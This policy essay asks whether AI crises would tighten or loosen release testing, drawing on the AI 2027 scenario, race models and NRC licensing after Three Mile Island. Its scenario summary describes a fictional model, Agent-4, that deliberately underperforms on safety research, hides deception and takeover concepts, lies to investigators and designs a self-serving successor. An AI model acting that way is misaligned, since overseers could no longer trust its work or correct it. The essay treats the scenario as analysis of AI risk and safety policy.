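# Whether AI-related crises would tighten or loosen AI release requirements

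## The question and the assumption behind it

A new AI system usually has to pass some tests before a company puts it into use. Legislatures require a few of these tests, officials press companies to accept others, and companies add their own, such as checks on whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. A release requirement is any test, review, approval or waiting period that a product must get through before anyone puts it into use, whoever imposes it. For AI, the most important requirements apply to frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the most capable level of their time.

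Many scenarios of AI catastrophe assume that in an emergency, governments and companies would drop pre-release tests to move faster. The history of older technologies gives some reason to doubt this. After accidents with reactors, aircraft and drugs, governments mostly made testing stricter, although some epidemics and international rivalries sped products into use.

### One scenario, two endings

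In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might escape human control. It centres on two fictional companies, OpenBrain, the American leader in AI, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. By September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 at about fifty times human thinking speed, and they make a year of progress in AI algorithms each week.

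Then OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Its work on some safety research tasks improves when random noise disturbs the model, which would make sense if it had been using part of its ability to do the work badly on purpose. Probes also repeatedly detect concepts of deception and AI takeover in its internal activity. The safety team wants to shelve the model pending more tests. The company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is all circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

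In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company executives. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4 inside the company. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up America's lead. As a compromise, the chief executive suggests continuing at almost full speed with more safety training and better monitoring.

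The story splits here. In one version, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Quick retraining removes the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 then designs a successor to serve its own interests, and in 2030 AI kills nearly everyone. In the other version, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain locks the memory that the copies share, brings in several dozen outside researchers, catches Agent-4 in contradictory lies and shuts it down. But the safer replacement speeds up AI research only about twentyfold, compared with seventyfold for Agent-4, and OpenBrain loses its lead.

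Two committee members changing sides would account for the whole difference between the two endings. The memo, the angry public and the rival two months behind are the same in both. The story explains the slowdown by public pressure and the members' own fears, but both were present before the endings split, so they cannot explain why the committee carried on in the other ending. The story leaves open what leads a committee to slow down or carry on, and evidence from real crises can help answer that question.

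The assumption of haste is clearer in the months before the fork. In July 2027 OpenBrain gives outside evaluators only a week with a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini. One evaluator retrains it on public data about biological weapons, and the retrained model gives alarmingly good instructions for amateurs. OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini anyway, on its own servers, where users cannot retrain it that way. By August the White House has concluded that it must keep developing more capable AI or lose catastrophically to China.

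### Accident crises and outside emergencies

The committee in *AI 2027* votes on use inside the company, not on sale to the public, so "put into use" has to cover both. A narrower meaning would miss models used only inside the company. In the story, OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counted only external deployment, so the British government knows nothing about its strongest models.

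Whether a crisis tightens or loosens release requirements may depend on the kind of crisis. In an accident crisis, people see the product as the cause of the harm. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft. In an outside emergency, the cause is something else, such as an epidemic or a rival's advance, and people see the product as a remedy. US regulators authorised Covid-19 vaccines for emergency use in December 2020, months before they fully approved any of them.

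The same AI-related event can be an accident crisis to some people and an outside emergency to others. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, describe a possible case in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggest that if a terrorist used AI to make a devastating bioweapon, AI companies might answer that the real risk was AI in the wrong hands, and that the companies must now "rush ahead to build a better pandemic-defense AI."

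### How to judge a change

It can be hard to tell whether release requirements have tightened or loosened, because what a company must test, how long the testing takes and who can block a release can change in opposite directions. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), called for a voluntary framework that adds a step, in which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get them. But the order also commits the administration to having the best technology "deployed rapidly to confront any and all threats." In the same month, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department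 office that tests AI models, to pause its public reports. The instruction didn't affect the tests, but outsiders could see less of the results.

Changes to release requirements also differ in form. A legislature can pass a law, an official can issue an order under an existing law, a government can informally pressure a company, or a company can decide for itself. All but a new law can happen within days. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models off the market. Later that month White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, the first such request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the order against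 Anthropic worked as an implicit threat, which made the request to OpenAI voluntary "in name only." If Conner is right, a change that is voluntary on paper can be compulsory in practice. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the sequence of events fits his reading.

Speed is the time between the crisis and the moment the new requirement takes effect. Durability is how long the requirement lasts once attention has moved on. A requirement that takes effect quickly may not last. OpenAI began its restricted preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26, and by July 8 the administration had cleared a broad launch, so the restriction lasted less than two weeks. Statutes usually last much longer, but they can still be overridden. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* expected the federal government to target the most comprehensive state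 legislation, including California's. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September 2026 Senate draft that would tighten requirements by letting Washington block unsafe models and loosen them by overriding state AI laws.

### Five questions for every case

Knowing that requirements tightened or loosened does not explain why. Five questions help to compare one crisis with another:

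1. Do people see the product as the cause of the harm or as the remedy?
2. How visible is the cost of waiting, that is, the harm or loss that people expect from each further week of testing?
3. Is there a rival who will not wait?
4. Does someone already have the power to stop a release?
5. Is a worked-out proposal at hand?

Some of these overlap with a checklist in *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 essay on the web forum LessWrong. A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that shows a larger danger and could prompt action against it. The essay lists eight criteria for an effective warning shot, including that people attribute the event to AI and that it turns them against further AI development. Its writers favour an immediate halt to the development of more capable AI and oppose waiting for a disaster to persuade people, so they have a reason to stress how warning shots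 can fail, but their examples are still useful.

People could disagree about both the cause of an AI-related crisis and the remedy. If someone used AI to start a pandemic, investigators might never establish it. The origin of Covid-19 is still unresolved, and showing that an AI model had helped would be harder than tracing a virus. The company that ran the model would probably have kept the conversation only if it had recognised it as dangerous, and it might prefer to hide what it found. Meanwhile doctors would be using AI against the disease, and *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* predicts that the pandemic would become "a clear excuse to accelerate" AI. The paper sees the same problem with cyberattacks. After criminals or spies use a model to break into networks, its maker can reply, as Anthropic did in 2025, that defenders need the same abilities. People could disagree even about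 a near miss that everybody traced to AI. The paper calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation," and says that what alarms one person can seem to another like a minor bug that engineers can easily patch.

For a crisis to loosen release requirements, people have to notice the harm that waiting causes. In an epidemic, newspapers print the number of deaths every day, so the harm from each further week of trials is obvious. The losses from keeping an airliner on the ground fall mostly on its maker and on airlines. Two cyberattacks discussed in the LessWrong essay suggest how much visibility matters. In 2015 hackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, a sophisticated attack that made little lasting impression outside the security community. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel supplier in the southeastern United States, never reached the pipeline's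 controls, but the company stopped pumping, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House became involved. Both cases involve harm from an attack, but visibility probably matters in the same way for harm from delay. Releasing a coding assistant slightly later mostly doesn't create victims people can count, as delaying a cure by a month does.

How much a rival matters depends on what decision-makers believe about it. In *AI 2027*, everyone who argues against slowing down points to DeepCent, the Chinese rival. Yet China, being behind, wants an arms control treaty as early as August 2027, and in the race ending its leader offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, so it might well have waited. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why America should stop when it is winning, and the President agrees with them. Rivals can also be domestic. In a later scenario from the same group,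 the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two strong competitors only one month behind, a choice based on several companies competing for the lead at the start of 2026. A domestic rival should be less of an obstacle to restraint where the government has the authority to order all its companies to wait, since it cannot give that order to a foreign company.

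Whether somebody does depends partly on the law. A commentary on the June 2026 order in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory licence for AI models without an existing statute or a new act of Congress. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's models with export controls, a power that existed for other purposes. An official who already holds such a power can act in an afternoon, without first winning a political fight to get it. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's weaker American competitors face that fight in July 2027, when they call for immediate regulation to slow the leader but find that the President already supports it.

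According to the LessWrong essay, the policies adopted in a crisis are also often ones that already exist and look easy. The AI Futures Project seems to share this view. In the slowdown ending of its scenario, Congress responds to public anger about AI with payments to displaced workers, much like the ones it made during Covid. The President then gives OpenBrain the computing power of trailing companies, under a contingency plan the White House had drawn up months before. Neither measure is a test of AI models. Outside the scenario, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules in the week of the June 2026 order, while two members of the House were circulating a bipartisan draft bill, as Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of the blueprint. Companies and legislators may propose quite different rules, so it matters whose plan is ready when a crisis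 comes.

### The rules in December 2026

No US federal statute requires a company to get approval before releasing a frontier model. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 was complete in August but still unpublished in mid-October. People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers only closed models, not open ones, which anyone can download (*Scoop*, 2026). CAISI tests models before release by agreement with their makers. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't require prior approval. US companies have signed its code of practice. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes SB 53, New York's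 RAISE Act (due to take effect in January 2027) and Illinois's SB 315 as a harmonised approach among the states.

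## Theory: why a crisis can push either way

### How accidents lead to stricter tests

Many disasters get a few weeks of attention and change no laws. John Kingdon, an American political scientist, tried to explain why in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reports that Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams. The problem stream contains the troubles that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream contains proposals that have already been worked out. The politics stream contains the party balance, the wishes of interest groups and the public mood as politicians perceive it. When the streams meet, people with a favoured proposal have a short window in which they can get it adopted. An accident mainly affects the problem stream. It can't supply the proposal, and it may or may not change the politics.

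Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis that pushes a problem to the front in this way, but so loosely that even a politician's personal experience could count. In 1997 Thomas Birkland, who co-wrote *During Disaster*, gave a stricter definition. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It harms a particular area or group, or reveals that greater harm to one is possible, and officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland called such events "potential" because nobody knows beforehand how much attention they will attract.

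Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill law for years when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. The spill broke the deadlock, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. School shootings are just as sudden and get as much coverage, but they seldom change policy. DeLeo and colleagues attribute this to conflict over what the problem is, in which each side fills the debate with its own account of the cause, partly to crowd out the others. They also cite research finding that a single flood rarely created an opportunity for policy change, while repeated floods more often did. Policy might therefore change little after a first AI accident but much more after several.

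The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Science* in 1987 that an accident's death toll is a poor guide to its wider effects, because people respond to what the accident signals about future risk. A train crash can kill many people without much wider effect, since passengers believe they understand trains. But a small accident in an unfamiliar system can change a whole industry if people take it as a sign of worse to come, as many did after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. When Slovic and other psychologists had people rate dozens of hazards, the hazards differed most in how much dread they inspired and how new and poorly understood they seemed. Nuclear power rated high on both. AI would probably rate high on at least the second, although ordinary chatbot use makes it more familiar every year.

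Officials also have their own careers to think about. The political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame than about winning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. A regulator is likewise blamed more for approving a drug that kills people than for holding back one that would have saved as many. The victims of a harmful drug can be identified, as can the official who approved it, while people who die without a helpful drug seldom know that it could have saved them. So a regulator has reason to demand more tests than an even weighing of lives would justify, especially after an accident. Maestas, in *Extraordinary Events and Public Opinion*, notes that strong emotions during a catastrophe are especially powerful when people also blame government agencies or officials.

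This argument fits frontier AI less well than it fits drugs. No US official has to approve a frontier model, so no official would have approved a harmful one. After an accident, voters would be more likely to blame officials for having no rule. Fear of that blame could still lead officials to tighten requirements, but they would first need a new power or an old one they could extend to frontier models, as the Commerce Department did with export controls in June 2026.

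### How emergencies and rivals lead to haste

Fear of blame can also make a regulator hurry. An article in Science Norway explains that blame in a prolonged crisis centres more on how organisations respond than on what caused it, and that people judge governments especially harshly for failing to act. An epidemic lasts for months, and a regulator waiting for trial results has to defend the wait every day. Fear of blame may therefore lead the same regulator to demand extra tests after a drug scandal and waive some tests in an epidemic.

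Congress also concentrated on responding to Covid-19. It passed eleven laws on the pandemic between March and August 2020. DeLeo and colleagues found that these laws funded economic relief, testing and care, or relaxed the rules of existing programmes, and that none was designed to prevent another pandemic. Their data end in 2020, and they expected Congress to reform public health after the emergency.

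A rival gives decision-makers another reason to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability level, which determines how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the logic that a firm cutting safety to improve its chances encourages its competitors to do the same.

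The effect is easiest to calculate when two teams know each other's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead by *d* and chooses safety *x*, the probability that no disaster follows if it wins. The other team can overtake only by choosing safety below *x* − *d*. If no disaster follows, it gets 1 for winning and 1 − *e* for losing, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. It therefore does better by overtaking if *x* − *d* > (1 − *e*)*x*, or *ex* > *d*. To stay in front, the leader must keep its safety at or below *d*/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses safety of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. Halving the enmity or doubling the lead would double its safety to 0.4. A leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity can be completely safe without being overtaken.

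In this model, news that a rival has nearly caught up makes the leader less careful, even if the technology hasn't changed. Extra teams can have the same effect by narrowing the lead. If capabilities are spread evenly at random, the average gap between first and second place is a third of the whole range with two teams and a sixth with five. *Racing to the Precipice* also finds that the danger grows as the teams learn more about each other. But its teams choose only once, and they can't sign an agreement, answer to a regulator or watch each other slow down. The model therefore explains why a company or country would want to cut safety, but not whether anyone would stop it.

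In newer models, the teams make more than one decision. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while facing a shared risk of disaster. The firms can keep racing forever only when that risk is low. An accident that convinced both firms the risk was high could therefore end a race that a rival's advance had started. In this model, a slower pace is harder to sustain when firms can't see each other's capabilities, whereas in the 2013 model ignorance of rivals reduced the danger. The difference is probably that the firms now decide repeatedly, and a firm that is willing to slow down for as long as its rival does has to be able to see what the rival is doing.

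An experiment gives some reason to doubt that people reliably become more careful as risk rises. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people up and had them choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. An unsafe choice moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one and paid more, but it raised the chance of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that players facing the 90% maximum would be more careful than those facing 60%, but they found no difference.

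Players responded more to their rivals' behaviour. In the fullest analysis, which covered 338 people, an unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by roughly 80%, other things equal. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned that analysis in advance, and the effect just reached statistical significance in one version and missed it in another. Their experiment also doesn't test Fudenberg and Koh's result, because each player risked only their own setback, while an AI disaster could hit both sides.

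### A worked example

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how these pressures combine. Suppose a company has finished a model but must test it for four weeks before release. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous models that the test catches, *H* the harm that a dangerous model would do, *c* the loss from each week of waiting, and *t* the number of weeks. The test is worth keeping if the harm it prevents on average, *p* × *s* × *H*, is greater than the loss from waiting, *c* × *t*.

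| Situation | Harm prevented | Cost of waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any crisis | 1% × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5 | 1 × 4 = 4 | Keep, narrowly |
| Accident crisis | 5% × 0.5 × 1,000 = 25 | 1 × 4 = 4 | Keep, and tighten |
| Outside emergency | 1% × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5 | 10 × 4 = 40 | Waive |
| Both at once | 5% × 0.5 × 1,000 = 25 | 10 × 4 = 40 | Waive |
| Both at once, two-week test | 5% × 0.5 × 1,000 = 25 | 10 × 2 = 20 | Keep |

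An accident raises *p*, the estimated chance of danger, and an outside emergency raises *c*, the weekly cost of testing. If both happen, the four-week test costs more than the harm it prevents, so waiving it is better even though the model is five times as likely to be dangerous as before the crisis. A two-week test would still be worth running if it caught as many dangerous models as the four-week test. If it caught only 40% of dangerous models, it would prevent harm of 20 at a cost of 20 and break even. Dividing the harm prevented by the weekly cost gives the maximum length of a worthwhile test: five weeks before the crisis, 25 after an accident, half a week in an outside emergency and two and a half weeks if both happen. A government that wants to keep testing during an emergency therefore has a reason to develop faster tests beforehand.

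An accident can also show that the test was worse than people thought. If *p* rose to 5% but *s* fell from 0.5 to 0.05, the test would prevent harm of only 2.5 and would no longer be worth four weeks. The government would then need a better test, or it could forbid the release, an option the calculation leaves out. A better test may be hard to design for AI. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Will there be warning shots?* that NASA's engineers could trace the fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew in 1967 to its probable cause, worn wiring beside a leaking coolant line in a cabin full of pure oxygen. But when an AI model misbehaves, they write, its makers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

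The result also depends on whose losses the calculation includes. A company that expected to pay for only a tenth of the harm would compare 0.5 with 4 and skip the test even before the crisis. A regulator whom nobody blames for delay would treat *c* as almost zero and keep nearly any test. In a race, the company's loss from waiting includes the chance of losing its lead, so *c* can rise sharply when a rival announces a new model, even if the public loses nothing by waiting.

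### The dispute over an AI disaster

Writers on AI risk disagree about whether people would see a disaster involving AI as an accident or as an emergency that calls for more AI. The LessWrong post *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* argues that the reaction would be harsh if a lab caused the disaster. It responds to an argument it attributes to the writer David Chapman, that governments went back to ignoring pandemics after Covid-19 killed millions of people, and that an AI disaster would have the same outcome. The post replies that a pandemic is a natural event, which leaves only dull institutional failures to complain about. A disaster at an AI lab would have a culprit, probably a large technology company that many people already disliked. The post argues that AI research would have nearly shut down if the media had been able to blame such a lab for millions of deaths.

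Birkland's definition supports this reply. DeLeo and colleagues compared Covid-19 with the definition and found a clear match only on harm. The virus spread over weeks and across the world, and officials knew about it before most of the public did. A disaster that began at one company on one day would fit the definition much better. But some AI harms could build up slowly, and Covid-19 may be the better comparison for those.

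Commenters on the LessWrong post pointed to other differences between reactors and pandemics. Restricting an industry takes much less public money than preparing for a pandemic, and the anti-nuclear movement seemed larger than any lobby for pandemic preparedness. Another commenter noted that nuclear weapons programmes had largely escaped the restrictions, and suggested that an AI accident might likewise lead to a ban on the public buying powerful chips while the labs carried on. Such a ban would also be a harsh reaction, but it wouldn't require any more testing of frontier models.

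The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also warns of a harsh reaction. Its paper *The United States Must Avoid AI’s Chernobyl Moment* (2025) argues that one large AI disaster could destroy public trust, stall innovation and leave the United States behind its competitors. It notes that after the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Japan halted its plans for new reactors and Germany shut down all 17 of its reactors. These examples show that a reaction can spread to distant countries, but abandoning a technology is not the same as making its tests stricter. CNAS was also arguing against reported plans to dismantle the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, and the threat of a backlash helped its case that some safety work now would protect the industry later.

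Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger version of the Covid-19 objection. Before the pandemic, biosecurity experts already worried about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses deadlier or more contagious. Afterwards, many experts thought a laboratory leak might have started the pandemic. Few researchers do such work, so banning it would have disrupted little, yet in August 2025 the research continued "largely unfettered" around the world. The only change Yudkowsky and Soares mention is that the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it. The LessWrong post's argument could be defended on the grounds that nobody ever proved a leak, so the public had no culprit, but its prediction would then apply only to disasters whose cause is clear.

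An AI disaster could easily have no obvious cause. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* gives the example of an AI that controls intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients. Hospitals would report the deaths one at a time. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty software update, while the family of a prominent victim might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public would have settled on another explanation or lost interest. Despite the death toll, the event would fail Birkland's test of being sudden and known to everyone at once.

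Even a clear cause may not make a crisis an effective warning shot, according to a LessWrong essay that lists eight criteria for one. The essay's writers share the aims of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky and Soares's organisation. The criteria are that the event is likely, comes early enough, is visceral, sudden and unexpected, is attributed to AI, and causes a backlash against AI development, and that a policy response is ready. Most of these resemble conditions in Kingdon's and Birkland's work. The backlash criterion differs from a focusing event because it specifies the direction of the public's reaction. A focusing event draws attention, but people who are paying attention may demand more of the product as easily as less of it.

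The essay's military examples show how that could happen. The US military's Maven system, which uses AI to help find targets, has an estimated 80,000 users, and adding language models made targeting five times faster. A frightening demonstration of such a system would probably make generals want more of it. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with cutting casualties among its soldiers by up to 30%, so a public that saw armed robots in action might ask for more of them to keep its own soldiers alive. Either reaction would add pressure to deploy the next system sooner. According to the essay, even people who objected to armed robots might blame the manufacturers or the police departments using them, rather than the AI development that made the robots possible.

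Yudkowsky and Soares add a reason to expect people to learn the wrong lesson from AI accidents. They think a superintelligent AI would leave no survivors, so any disaster that people live to discuss will have come from a much weaker system, and its maker could blame that weakness. If a terrorist had tricked a model into helping, for example, the company might say that the model was too dumb to notice and that the solution was a smarter one. Companies do have an incentive to argue this way, but legislators facing angry voters need not accept the argument.

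Yudkowsky and Soares offer a counterexample to their own pessimism. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. Politicians could use a minor AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence research, even if the system at fault was nowhere near superintelligent. In Kingdon's terms, they would be attaching an existing proposal to a new problem. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want supporters of a ban in governments around the world before any disaster happens. Companies that want fewer tests can also prepare for a disaster in advance.

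## Nuclear licensing after Three Mile Island

The US government stopped licensing new reactors for almost a year after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Slovic's example of a small accident with large effects. At the time, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the independent federal agency that had taken over reactor safety in 1975, required a company to get a construction permit before building a plant and an operating licence before running it. The operating licence was the equivalent of an AI release requirement, and dozens of reactors with construction permits still lacked an operating licence.

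### A meltdown that released little radiation

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, pumps that supplied water to the steam generators failed at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened as designed when pressure rose in the cooling system. The valve then stuck open, letting cooling water escape as steam, while control room instruments indicated that it had closed. The operators had no gauge for the water level around the core, and other readings led them to think the system was filling up. They sharply reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted.

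The containment building held. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the roughly two million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 for a chest X-ray. Someone who stood at the edge of the site throughout the accident would have received less than 100 millirem, about what people there get from natural sources in a year. According to the NRC's history, the reactor held 66 million curies of iodine-131, of which less than 20 curies escaped, and two decades of health studies found no increase in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident. Iodine-131 levels around the plant were three times as high after Chernobyl in 1986 as after the plant's own accident.

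People at the time didn't have that reassurance. A hydrogen bubble had formed in the reactor vessel, and the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, feared it might explode. About 144,000 people left the area over five days. The NRC then worked out that the vessel held too little oxygen for the hydrogen to burn. In one survey after the accident, opponents of new reactors outnumbered supporters for the first time, although polls also found the public didn't want to close the existing ones.

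### The pause and the new rules

The NRC temporarily stopped issuing operating licences for new plants. It didn't have to wait for Congress, because it already had the power to grant or refuse them. The pause on loading fuel and testing at low power ended in February 1980. In August 1980, 17 months after the accident, North Anna 2 in Virginia received the first new full-power licence. An NRC list of the reactors still licensed in 2024 includes three that received their full-power licences in 1978 and none that received them in 1979. Over the nine years after North Anna 2, the agency licensed more than 40 other reactors, and in 1985 it allowed the undamaged Unit 1 at Three Mile Island to restart.

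Meanwhile President Carter had appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Its report, published in October 1979, called on the industry to change its attitude to safety "dramatically" and on the government to set strict standards. It also warned that a plant could comply with every regulation and still be unsafe. The commission wanted to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator who answered to the president, but to the industry's relief it did not ask for a moratorium on licensing. Carter kept the NRC's structure, replaced its chairman and asked Congress to strengthen the chairman's powers, according to Bowdoin College's *President Carter's Measured Response*, a page of course material. He also said that the country should go on building reactors once the reforms were in place.

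NRC staff gathered the lessons of the accident into an action plan, NUREG-0660, in 1980. The commissioners approved specific items from the plan, and the agency's director of licensing sent them out in a long letter, NRC's *NUREG-0737*, with a schedule for each item and the method the agency would use to check it. The letter went to companies applying for operating licences and to those that already had them, so applicants had to meet more requirements before starting up, and older reactors weren't exempt from the new requirements.

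Much of the NRC's new work concerned people. It tightened operator training, testing and licensing, and promoted simulators. It had companies reassess their control rooms and put at least two resident inspectors at every site. It also began to study how small faults could grow into large accidents, whereas before 1979 its staff and the industry had worried mostly about a break in a large pipe.

Few of these problems were new to the NRC. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980) reviewed eight investigations and found that the agency had known of many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but no one had passed on the information. According to the engineers Guerra and Khlaaf, a 1975 government study had rated this type of accident as one of the most probable. In January 1979, two months before the accident,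 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of that study's summary after critics questioned the study's methods. The resident inspector programme also predated the accident, having started in 1977.

Emergency planning caused the most trouble. Officials around Three Mile Island had been badly prepared, and Congress pressed the NRC to act. The agency began requiring each company to have a plan for evacuating everyone within ten miles of its plant, and federal officials would test the plan. These plans depended on help from state and local governments, which the NRC could not compel, so a governor could block a reactor by refusing to help.

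New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, used the evacuation requirement against the Shoreham plant on Long Island. State officials said the island could not be evacuated, and refused to take part in planning or drills. The NRC gave Shoreham a low-power licence, but the plant's owner eventually agreed not to operate it in return for concessions from the state. Massachusetts tried the same approach against Seabrook, just over the border in New Hampshire. In 1988 the NRC responded with a "realism rule". This let it judge a plan written by the company alone, on the assumption that state officials would do their best in a real emergency. Seabrook got its licence in 1990. The evacuation requirement survived, but the states lost much of their power to block a plant by refusing to cooperate.

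The industry also set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), before the end of 1979, after the Kemeny Commission told companies to set and police their own standards of excellence. INPO can embarrass the operator of a badly run plant in front of its peers, but it can't refuse a licence. It therefore added a check on how companies ran their reactors, but no formal step before start-up.

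### Whether the accident ended reactor building

The dates of reactor orders cast doubt on the popular account that Three Mile Island finished nuclear power in the United States because the rules that followed made reactors too slow and expensive to build. US utilities placed their last reactor order of that era in 1978, the year before the accident, and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, calculate that 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

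*Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011), a blog post by the same two energy researchers, sets out the argument more fully. Electricity demand had grown by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, and utilities had ordered plants expecting that growth to continue. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth fell to around 3%. Utilities normally keep 15–20% more capacity than peak demand requires. In 1975 they had 35% more, and the surplus stayed at 30% or above until at least 1984. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which especially hurt companies borrowing for a decade to build one plant. Some had also begun construction with as little as a tenth of the design complete. A 1978 law opened electricity generation to independent competitors, so investors could no longer count on customers to pay for cost overruns.

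The accident may still have contributed to some of the 60% of cancellations that came after it. Koomey and Hultman accept that the new rules raised costs and delayed some plants already under construction, but they don't quantify either effect. These effects are hard to isolate in their construction data. The shortest construction time was around five years for plants begun between 1966 and 1972, rose sharply for those begun in 1973, and peaked for those begun in 1974. The plants begun in 1973 and 1974 may have been just far enough along in 1979 for changes to be expensive, but their owners also had good reason to build slowly because they had too much capacity and faced very high interest rates. France, Germany and Britain also had rising costs and delays, without a comparable accident.

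Others blame the accident or the regulators more. In 1994 the consulting firm Towers Perrin, working for the industry's lobby group, accused the NRC of "pricing nuclear power out of the competitive energy marketplace." But it was criticizing the agency's whole approach and did not isolate the cost of the rules that followed the accident. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue in a working paper that the accident turned public opinion and halted the growth of the US reactor fleet. They estimate that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths and 55 billion tons of carbon dioxide. This is a useful estimate of what the country lost by not building reactors, but blaming the accident for that loss assumes that utilities would otherwise have started ordering again, despite their surplus capacity and the cost of borrowing. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear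 Power in the USA*, an industry account, calls the accident a major setback but gives cheaper gas generation and frequent construction delays as the main reasons nobody started a new reactor between 1977 and 2013.

I think the evidence favours Koomey and Hultman on new orders, and leaves the effect on half-built plants open.

Three Mile Island gives only limited support to CNAS's fear that one accident could stall the AI industry. Utilities had mostly stopped ordering reactors for other reasons, and the NRC kept licensing the ones they finished.

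In 1979, the answers to nearly all of the five questions favoured restraint. People saw the reactor as the cause of the harm, spare generating capacity meant that waiting would cause few problems, and no rival was likely to pull ahead if the United States paused. The NRC could already withhold licences, and its staff knew of many of the faults that needed fixing.

### How long the tightening lasted

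The NRC began to simplify its procedures within a decade of the accident. Seabrook's owners had applied for a construction permit in 1973 and waited 17 years for permission to operate, whereas the owners of Yankee Rowe, an early plant in Massachusetts, had completed the whole process in four. In the late 1980s the agency moved to combine the construction and operating approvals into one, while worries about acid rain and global warming were making nuclear power more attractive.

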